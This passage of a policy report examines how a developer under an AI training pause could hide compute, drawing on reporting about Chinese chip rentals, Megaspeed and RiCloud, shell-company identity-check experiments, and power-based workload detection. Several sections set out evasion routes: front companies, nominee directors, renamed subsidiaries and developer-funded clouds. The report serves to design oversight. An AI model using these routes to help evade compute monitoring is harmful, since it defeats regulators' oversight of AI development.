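When a company rents chips through a chain of intermediaries, possibly nobody on the supply side knows who the user is. That would defeat a customer check unless the law banned anonymous rentals or required the broker to identify the account holder.

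But anonymity seems harder to maintain for large training runs. These platforms began by pooling scattered machines, which generally can't train large models because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Operators like Aw therefore built bigger clusters in one place, often with a particular customer's needs in mind. Aw evidently knew something about his customers, since he could say that a Beijing company was using the Brisbane servers and that he was planning a Blackwell cluster for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. He said nobody was breaking the export rules because his customers were legally Singaporean. Nvidia declined to comment.

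Globes also reports that Amazon's cloud business refused to rent computing power to an AI start-up in Shanghai, according to Joseph Tse, who had worked there. The start-up instead went to one of the decentralized services, which arranged more than 400 H100 servers in a California data center to train its model. Tse worried that flaws in the blockchain system might let someone steal code or data, and he thought it would be hard to hold anyone responsible.

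Renting GPUs anonymously wasn't especially expensive. One platform, Edge Matrix Computing, offered large buyers H100s for less than $2 an hour each. At $2 an hour, renting 2,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $8.6 million, a small expense for a leading AI developer. However, the platform might not have had that many H100s in one building.

### Rentals after Washington began to object

By the summer of 2026, Chinese companies had more reason not to disclose their chip rentals. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using servers with Blackwell chips in Thailand. In August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government apparently had no register of cloud customers in which it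 could look this up.

In October the Financial Times reported that Tencent had leased about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for five years, a deal worth an estimated $7 billion. The reports mention no intermediary. Tencent planned to use the chips first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to run them, but Oracle cancelled the deal after it became public, according to Exame's *Oracle cancela acordo de US$ 7 bilhões com Tencent* (2026).

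The Financial Times reported that Oracle canceled the lease within weeks because US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company answered its questions, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). If the report is right, officials stopped a very large training project by talking to the provider, without needing a new rule. They would not have known whom to call if an obscure company had signed the lease.

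Nscale later agreed to supply Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts of computing capacity, worth about $3 billion, the Financial Times reported on December 1, 2026. The newspaper, relying on internal documents and people familiar with the arrangements, said this included previously undisclosed deals with Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent would get access to around 6,000 Blackwell chips in Indonesia from early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report either, according to Boursorama's *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*.

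Moonshot's case shows that identifying a customer may not reveal how it uses the chips. Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot was probably training on the chips in Thailand. CNBC then reported that the company had looked for clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. Two of CNBC's sources said it mainly wanted to serve its users, while a third knew of interest in training, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026). None of them knew of a completed deal. Moonshot did not comment on the White House accusation and had not answered CNBC when the story appeared.

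For a developer under a pause, the difference between those accounts could decide whether it had broken its promise.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, as it has disputed another report. A contract alone may therefore not establish who used the chips, but payment records and login data could help an investigator check.

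### How long the names stayed out of the news

Nvidia has told cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Its sales teams reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and existing leases could continue. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the policy. To comply, a provider has to know which of its customers are Chinese. But a provider that goes by place of registration could count a Chinese firm's front company in Singapore as non-Chinese.

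Nobody can calculate from these cases how often hidden rentals are discovered, because the undiscovered ones are not included. These rentals were also easier to find because most involved thousands of chips and well-known companies, and journalists were already looking for Chinese customers. An American developer working through a little-known American firm would attract less attention, although an employee who knew about a broken safety promise might have a stronger reason to talk.

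Even the successful investigations took months. The Financial Times named Tencent about five months after Datasection announced its first order. ByteDance's name became public fifteen months after Nscale first signed the loan for the chips in Norway. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, so investigations this slow would have revealed a secret rental to the public only long after the pause ended.

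## Companies that passed vetting while their owners or purpose stayed unclear

Know-your-customer rules make cloud providers responsible for checking their customers, so the rules work only if the provider itself is what it appears to be. The 2024 US proposal would have let providers certify their own procedures each year without needing a license first. In practice, Nvidia does much of the vetting of providers when it decides which companies may join its partner program and get early access to its chips. The Commerce Department does some when it reviews export licenses.

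Journalists have raised doubts about four companies that passed one of these reviews: Megaspeed, Aivres, RiCloud AI and New Matrix. Their reports don't establish that any of the four broke the law. Some of the information the journalists found was already in public registers.

### Megaspeed's owners and managers

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to a Bloomberg report that The Business Times republished as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

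It isn't clear which event Bloomberg counts as the company's creation. According to business filings summarized in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and renamed Megaspeed in March 2023. Hindustan Times' *Megaspeed, the Singapore-based firm at the heart of the Nvidia 'spying' row* reports that it joined Nvidia's partner program in November 2023. Its present owner, the Singapore company Swiftdata, was only weeks old at the time. Nvidia approved a company that reported no revenue for 2023.

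A registry search today shows that Megaspeed has two listed officers, both Singapore citizens, and a parent company that shares an address with one of them. The search also shows Megaspeed's old 7Road name. Megaspeed split in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation.

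The register is less clear about who ran Megaspeed. According to press reports, Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023, after eight months. Yet she was chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Singapore's government describes her as a former chief executive, chairperson and one of the company's key controllers. Police there warned her for knowingly providing inaccurate information that played down her role, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The police found insufficient evidence that she committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

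The "substantial control" test in the 2024 proposal should cover a person in this position. But a provider would normally apply the test by asking the company who controls it, and the Singapore police did not get an accurate answer when they asked.

Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show that its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion while it spent only $844,555 on investing activities. It apparently acquired most of those assets without paying cash up front, perhaps on credit or under leases. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a warning sign. A supplier that read these accounts would have had good reason to ask who was financing the chips.

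C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. It describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China, but could not confirm those ties.

### What site visits could settle

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data center capacity seemed to explain, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia cited its own inspections. In November it had said the chips were "where they are supposed to be", and in December it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that relayed the Bloomberg story. Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*

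Bloomberg later reported that in 2024 Megaspeed told investors its largest data center was in a "specific area" of an unnamed country. Megaspeed illustrated it with a rendering of the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai site planned for up to 800,000 servers. Bloomberg then found bank filings in which Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at the site, had pledged a rack of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan.

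Reporters learned most from a lender's paperwork, as with Nscale's loan in Norway. The filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered it into a public warranty database and found that the manufacturer was Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, but Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed that it is a Megaspeed service provider and called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation".

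An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the sales records, which is a good test for smuggling. But this test is close to useless for finding a hidden training run, because every chip would be in its rack while the paused developer's engineers logged in remotely.

### Whether Megaspeed is on the blacklist

The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US export blacklist, on November 23, 2026 (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Reports differ on whether Megaspeed is blacklisted mainly because its status changed that day. One of the six linked companies is its parent, Swiftdata, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Suppliers now need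 a license to send any of these companies items covered by US export controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications with a "presumption of denial" (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)).

Some earlier reports refer to a different list, Nvidia's own "no sell" list. Nvidia added Megaspeed to it in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) goes through the statement step by step. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement.

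BIS listed the companies because it saw a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, which is a judgment about the future rather than a finding of guilt. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government decided to put the company on the Entity List. During that time, a landlord or lender that checked the list for Megaspeed's name would have found no match. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, criticized the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Nvidia, asking whether it had known its client and whether it had been selling to "pass-through shell companies".

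Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, thinks the listing will do very little. BIS did not apply the provision that would extend the listing to foreign-made products, so he expects Megaspeed could still obtain chips made abroad (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). The gap may matter less than he suggests, since the November 2026 rule on remote access separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

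### Aivres, formerly Inspur Systems

Megaspeed bought most of its first $2 billion of Nvidia chips through Aivres Systems, the California server maker that also supplied the machines INF Tech rented in Indonesia. Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems. The Commerce Department put its Chinese parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023, and by that August an Inspur company was using the name Aivres for the American unit in its interim report, according to Asia Times.

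Nvidia vetted Aivres too. It classifies the company as an "elite" compute partner, its top tier, according to a CBS News investigation summarized in Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*.

Aivres's link to Inspur was easy to find. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a member of the Inspur group, according to International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Its ownership may have changed since, because a commentator quoted in Asia Times says Aivres is no longer a subsidiary of the group's listed company. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added six more Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List (TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*), but Aivres was not among them.

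The New York Times analyzed trade records and found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, which went to Megaspeed and to Aolani, a Malaysian company. Both companies rent computing power to Alibaba and ByteDance.

The records do not establish that anyone transferred chips to China illegally. According to PC Gamer, lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that Aivres's earlier Indonesian sale was consistent with the export rules of the time. Aivres did not respond to the newspaper. Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), an AI incident database entry, treats the renaming as a way around the controls and mentions federal investigations, but its summary is AI-generated.

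Nvidia could legally sell chips to Aivres even if it knew exactly who owned the company. The Entity List applies to the companies named on it, and selling chips to a Californian company such as Aivres is not an export.

A list of paused developers would have a similar weakness if cloud providers only checked customers' names against it. A developer could rename a subsidiary and sell it to a friendly investor, and the subsidiary would then pass both the name check and the ownership check. A provider would have to ask about former names and owners to notice the connection, and few of the proposed customer checks require this.

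### RiCloud AI and the whisky importer

RiCloud AI of San Jose became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred cloud partner. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. CBS News identified the parent from corporate filings and other ownership records, which C4ADS examined at its request, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s China link revealed?* Listed companies normally publish the names of their subsidiaries, so Nvidia could presumably have found the parent easily, and may well have done so. Nvidia has not publicly explained what it checked before approving RiCloud.

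CBS News also examined the managers of the parent company, Yuxing. Its chief executive has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military. The chairman used to head Global Switch, a data center company that Australia's defense department dropped as a provider in 2024 over national security concerns. These facts might justify further questions, but they aren't evidence of a violation, and the US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of one.

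RiCloud's size was also in doubt. GIBO Holdings, an animation company, announced a partnership with RiCloud in *GIBO Signs Core Partnership Agreement with Ricloud, a NVIDIA Cloud Partner* (2025), dated December 2. It claimed that RiCloud had three gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide and worked with over 20 governments and state bodies. Three gigawatts is more than three times the active capacity of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, and a company about ten weeks old is very unlikely to have been running that much. The figure may include planned sites or other companies' data centers, and visiting a few of the sites would have shown whether it did.

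Nvidia records sales to RiCloud as American because RiCloud's headquarters are in San Jose. Until November 2025, Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' billing addresses. Switching to headquarters location moved another $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to China, but RiCloud would count as American under either method. Only a check on its ultimate parent would show the connection to Shenzhen. Because of that parent, Nvidia would need a license to export advanced chips to a RiCloud site in Malaysia, but it can sell them to RiCloud inside the United States without one.

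CBS News also noted that some of RiCloud's customers had no obvious connection with high-performance computing. In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, for $120 million, to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. At eight chips per server, the lease covers 2,400 chips, about as many as INF Tech used in Indonesia.

A whisky importer may change its business, and many companies have moved into AI from unrelated fields (CoreWeave's founders were commodities traders who mined cryptocurrency). The importer may also intend to rent the servers out again. The reports do not show who will use them. If the 2024 proposal had become law, RiCloud, as a US person, would have been responsible for finding out. It would have had to verify its Taiwanese customer and record that customer's owners, though the proposal did not require anyone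 to verify RiCloud.

### New Matrix's two addresses

In 2026, after a review for national security risks, the US Commerce Department cleared New Matrix, a Chinese company, to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into servers. The New York Times looked for the company, and its report is available in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

New Matrix was 17 months old when the report appeared. Its listed address was an unfinished office in a Beijing industrial park, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company wasn't in the building's directory, and the property managers had no record of it. In early November, its website listed no staff or job openings.

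When the Commerce Department approved New Matrix, the company was registered at a compound on the edge of Beijing that thousands of other firms also give as their official address. That fall, it moved on paper to the industrial park with the empty office. An official who looked up the original address in a Chinese company database could have seen that it was a registration address. Such addresses are common in China and elsewhere, but they are a reason to ask where the company planned to assemble servers.

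Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the corporate records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records believe New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with the fund, but the newspaper does not claim to have proved this.

In September, the newspaper had reported that Maginfra, another young Chinese company with a license for H200s, had an apparently deserted office that the building's receptionists knew nothing about. Maginfra shares personnel and patents with Inspur, the group behind Aivres, and analysts believe it is an Inspur offshoot. Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

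BIS says it reviews all applications carefully, and Nvidia says the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the *NYT* report. The Commerce Department has approved about two dozen companies, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD. It may have had information about New Matrix that reporters did not have.

New Matrix and Maginfra seem to have received approval as assemblers, with other customers as the ultimate buyers, so even a perfect check on New Matrix would not have identified who would use the chips. The license conditions require the recipient to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and it is hard to see how a company with no visible staff would do that.

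### Small clouds with one large customer

Nvidia has good commercial reasons to find out whether a GPU cloud can build a data center and fill it. In late 2022, its chief executive questioned CoreWeave's founders for an hour and a half before deciding to invest, according to *Despite CoreWeave’s relentless pursuit of compute, questions remain about AI* (Albergotti, 2025). The founders recalled him asking why they had built their cloud the way they had and how they would compete with the tech giants. A company could answer such questions very well and still be working for a customer it doesn't name. Already having one very large customer may even be its best answer to how it will fill its data center.

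Renting 2,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $35 million, more than Nscale's total sales in 2025. A paused developer that hid a modest amount of training at a provider that small could easily become its main source of income.

A small cloud provider that has borrowed to buy chips for a single customer has probably met the people behind the contract, so it is less plausible that it doesn't know who owns the customer or what the chips are for. But it also has the strongest reason not to press for an answer. A large cloud company can turn away a suspicious customer and lose little, while the small provider might not survive the refusal. A rule that leaves the questions to the provider relies on it to take that risk.

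A regulator could make use of a provider's dependence on a few customers by requiring every provider to report any customer that brings in more than, say, a quarter of its revenue, and to name the party for which that customer is working. Each provider would file few such reports, and an auditor could check them against its accounts. Nscale already had to examine this dependence for its share prospectus, so such a report would have taken it little extra work.

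None of this helps if the developer is also behind the provider. A paused developer could finance a new GPU cloud, have someone it trusts run it, and become its only customer. RiCloud's ten weeks suggest that a new company can get Nvidia's approval before it has much of a record to examine. The new cloud would then have to check the developer's front company, and it could complete the paperwork without asking difficult questions.

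The remaining checks would have to come from the provider's suppliers, such as the chip supplier, the lender and the owner of the building. They could insist on knowing who the first customer is before committing. But US rules push them mainly to look for owners in China, and a cloud set up by Americans for an American developer would pass that test without giving false answers.

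## What a field experiment found about shell companies and identity checks

Journalists investigated Megaspeed and the other companies because something about them seemed odd, so their reports can't show how often ordinary identity checks fail. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured this in a different business. They posed as customers and asked company-formation agents around the world for shell companies that nobody could trace to their owners.

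Formation agents register companies for other people, often within days and for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Under Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards, each country's authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company. When the researchers began, hardly any government registry recorded the real owners, so in practice it was up to agents to collect proof of identity.

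### Thousands of requests

Around 2010 and 2011, the team sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, using the names of 21 invented consultants. They found the agents through Google searches, and nearly half were American. In the standard email, the consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his business confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. If the agent's reply didn't mention documents, the researchers asked again, but they never went on to buy a company.

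Agents answered about 39 percent of the emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, break down the results from a slightly lower count of 7,146 requests, which gives these shares of the 2,781 replies:

| Agent's reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Required a certified copy of a photo identity document | 25% |
| Required some identification, but less than that | 26% |
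| Required no identification | 22% |
| Refused the business | 27% |

By the researchers' standard, the 48 percent of replies in the middle two rows broke the international rule.

Caution about suspicious customers probably explains little of the silence from agents who didn't reply. To test whether these agents were quietly refusing, the researchers sent them an email asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too.

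The team also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for identification. Outside the main American sample, 8.4 percent of requests produced such an offer, so the count was 1 ÷ 0.084, or about 12. If every request had the same independent chance of success, a customer would have a 65 percent chance of at least one such offer after writing to 12 agents and an 89 percent chance after writing to 25, so a rule that most agents follow may do little to stop a patient customer.

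### Rich countries and offshore centers

Customers had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries or 8 in rich countries to get an untraceable company. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. Singapore came near the middle of the country ranking, well ahead of Britain.

American agents were among the worst at checking identity. In the main US sample, 41.5 percent of those who replied required no identification, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 American agents asked for certified documents. Agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, who often sell to foreigners, were especially lax. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes an American radio journalist who set up companies in Belize and Delaware in 2012. Only the firm that set up the Belize company checked his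 identity.

The United States had promoted the international standard but did not license or regulate formation agents, so the many American agents who ignored the standard had not been directly required to follow it. Several places that regulated their agents had nearly perfect compliance. According to EGAP's research brief *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, compliance seems to depend on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit the agents.

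Countries' written laws were a weak guide to whether agents complied. Findley and colleagues compared agents' behavior with a database of financial secrecy laws and found that differences in the laws accounted for about a sixth of the variation in compliance between countries (r² = 0.17). This is a reason to worry about the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers, which relied heavily on providers certifying their own procedures. The Commerce Department's power to inspect providers and request audits would probably have mattered more than self-certification, if the department had used it.

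### Which emails changed the agents' behavior

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. Other versions named the FATF standard, mentioned penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

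Emails meant to suggest corruption came from a consultant who worked in government procurement and was from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea. Emails meant to suggest terrorist financing came from a consultant who was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table gives the main results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent.

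| Version of the email | Company offered without identification | Certified identification required | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| FATF standard named | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

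Telling agents about the rule made no significant difference to how many offered an untraceable company, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem. Threatening penalties under the FATF standard made no significant difference either. In the United States, though, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service cut such offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. American agents apparently took their own tax authority more seriously than an international body. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that those in tax havens did respond to a mention of international law.

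Signs of terrorist financing made agents less likely to reply and less likely to offer an untraceable company. Signs of corruption also made agents less likely to reply, but no less likely to offer one, and fewer agents demanded certified documents. The FATF expects the reverse, a "risk-based approach" in which riskier customers get more scrutiny.

The evidence that offering extra money loosened identity checks is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that demands for certified documents "fell precipitously" when the customer offered to pay more, but they fell only from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. Offers to set up a company without any identification also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. If agents had been selling anonymity for extra money, those offers should have risen.

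A front company for a paused AI developer would most resemble the baseline customer. It could have a respectable owner in a respectable country and send a first email with no sign of a crime.

### The repeat, and a test on banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with just over 5,400 requests. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, so agents had not simply become more careless. The results showed no visible improvement after a decade of new rules on company ownership, but the list of agents had changed, and Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

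Banks are a closer comparison for a large cloud provider, because they have compliance departments and can face enormous fines. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked banks worldwide for corporate accounts, this time using real shell companies they had set up themselves. They found little or no difference between risky and harmless companies in how often banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner.

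*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft of the study (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), reports that about 5,000 banks received 15,563 emails and answered 22.7 percent of them. Banks refused more often when a company came from Pakistan or insisted on keeping its owner secret, but they tended to accept or reject such customers outright instead of checking them more closely. The companies' stated turnover, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference.

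The researchers think banks follow standard routines that leave little room for judging individual customers. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the FATF, complained in 2019 that compliance too often "just becomes a tick-box process". The same could easily happen in cloud computing, where a sales team that opens hundreds of accounts will probably send everyone the same form.

About a third of the replies that asked for further documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). A front company might have met such a request with a representative's passport. To check ownership properly, a bank must verify that the person exists and that she owns the company.

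Some formation agents sell a way around the second check by providing nominees. A nominee serves as a company's director or shareholder on another person's behalf, usually for legitimate reasons. In *Signatures for Sale*, Nielson and Sharman (2022) found that 14 percent of the agents willing to do business offered some form of nominee service without being asked. A paused developer that wanted a stranger's name on its front company could probably buy this service when it bought the company.

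### How far the results apply to cloud providers

The experiments measure how often businesses follow an identity rule when a stranger emails them. That is fairly similar to a small reseller opening accounts online, but much less similar to a contract for thousands of GPUs. A formation agent collects a small fee and may never hear from the customer again, while a GPU provider needs the customer to keep paying for months or years, and its engineers will probably talk to the customer's engineers.

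A large contract also gives the provider more to lose by asking awkward questions. The bank experiment can't show which effect is stronger. It varied the size of the customer's business, but no bank had a nine-figure contract at stake.

The researchers also recorded whether an agent asked for the right document, but did not test whether it would notice a false one. So even the agents with perfect records might have accepted a forged passport or a paid stand-in. The Ohio consultant in the earlier example would need neither, because she owns her company.

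### Ownership registers

The United States had begun to build an official register of company owners, which Egan and Heim hoped would help against shell companies. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, the law behind the register, over Donald Trump's veto in January 2021. The law originally required tens of millions of companies to report their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). An official investigating a front company could have used the register. Cloud providers could never check a customer's claims about its owners against the register, which was meant for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks.

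In August 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, made permanent the March 2025 exemption for companies formed in the United States and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. It cited privacy, the burden on businesses and other ways to find out who owns a company, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*. One such way is through banks, which must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. A front company's bank may therefore know who owns it, but a cloud provider has no right to see the bank's file.

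Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Narrows Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* explains. An American developer's front company could therefore stay out of the database whether it was formed in Ohio or Singapore. Foreign owners could also avoid reporting by forming an American company, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026). Lawsuits may yet change the rule. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) considers further challenges likely because the exemption greatly narrows a law that Congress has not repealed.

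Every EU country has to keep a register of beneficial owners. The registers were briefly open to everyone, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that general public access violated privacy rights. Under a 2024 directive, people with a legitimate interest can get access, including journalists who investigate money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify if it wanted to avoid dealing with money launderers, but probably not if it wanted to know whether a customer was helping a developer break a pause.

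Singapore has required companies to file the names of their controllers with the government since 2020, but only public agencies can see them. A provider can look up a company's officers and shareholders, and can find Megaspeed's parent that way. Since 2025, companies have also had to tell the registrar whom their nominee directors and shareholders represent, but the public can see only that they are nominees. The rule on directors comes close to requiring companies to disclose who really gives the orders, but it wouldn't cover an independent firm working under contract.

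Ownership registers are also unreliable if nobody checks the entries. Britain let anyone search its register but for years required no proof of what companies filed. Findley and colleagues found listings for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. These show that nobody was checking, but not how many believable entries were false, which a cloud provider would need to know. Nielson and Sharman also describe British shell companies with Cypriot nominees that were linked to the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbor, and they conclude that ownership registers need much stronger enforcement.

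Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. That should prevent registrations under obviously fake names such as "Mr XXXXXX", but a nominee can pass the check with a genuine passport.

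## How training workloads are identified, and how identification fails

An identity check can show a provider who signed a contract, but not whether the customer is training a model. Providers would have needed to find that out for the training reports in the 2024 US proposal. To do so, a provider has to infer from outside what the chips are doing, which is called workload identification.

In 2026, researchers built detectors that recognize ordinary training on a few chips almost every time. Their published tests don't cover clusters as large as those leading developers use. A provider that recognizes training also still doesn't know whose model it is.

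### What a provider can observe

The simplest evidence of a training workload is the customer's billing record. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers can already use their standard billing to monitor and limit how much computing power each customer uses. Providers also know how they have connected the chips. A customer who wants thousands of chips on one fast network probably intends to use them for a single large job, because many small jobs wouldn't need such a network.

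A provider can learn more about a workload from running the data center, without reading any code or data. How much it can learn depends on the type of rental. If the provider manages the operating system, it can read the counters built into each chip. But a customer who rents whole machines installs its own operating system and usually controls those counters.

| Signal | What it can indicate | If the customer rents whole machines |
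|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and duration | The most computation the customer can have done | Still visible |
| Interconnect | Whether the chips can work together on one large job | Still visible |
| Power draw | Whether the chips work in a steady, shared rhythm | Still visible on meters outside the machines |
| Utilization (how busy the chips and their memory are) | Constant heavy use, or use that follows demand | Usually hidden unless the customer runs the provider's monitoring software |
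| Network traffic | Regular exchanges between machines, or contact with outside users | Volume and timing visible at the provider's switches, traffic inside a machine hidden |
| Storage traffic | Bulk reading of data, or regular saving of a large model | Visible on shared storage, hidden on the machines' own disks |

Recording a chip's activity in more detail can greatly slow the workload. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, mention a much more detailed method that adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, which no customer would accept on a rented cluster.

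A provider that sells through a reseller can still measure the power and traffic of its machines, but it may not know how the reseller has divided them among customers. A block of 4,000 chips could be serving one customer or 400. The reseller knows how many customers it has, but it may have no access to the meters or switches. If the chip owner rents space in someone else's building, the landlord may have the best power data. Each company then has part of the evidence, and none has an obvious reason to combine it with the others'.

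### Why pre-training is recognizable

In pre-training, thousands of chips repeat the same step many times. Each chip processes its share of the data, first calculating the model's predictions (the forward pass) and then how to change the model's weights to improve those predictions (the backward pass). The chips exchange their results, update the weights and start the next batch together, so all of them have to wait for the slowest.

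Training makes the chips' power draw rise and fall at regular intervals. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models each training step as lasting roughly a second. In the model, the chips spend 55 to 80 percent of each step on heavy calculation, and their power draw drops by about 30 percent while they exchange results.

The rhythm becomes easier to detect as the cluster grows. Suppose each chip's power draw rises and falls by 250 watts. If 10,000 chips do this in sync, the total swings by 10,000 × 250 watts, or 2.5 megawatts. If they do it independently, most of the swings cancel out, and the typical total swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, reaching √10,000 × 250 watts, or 25 kilowatts.

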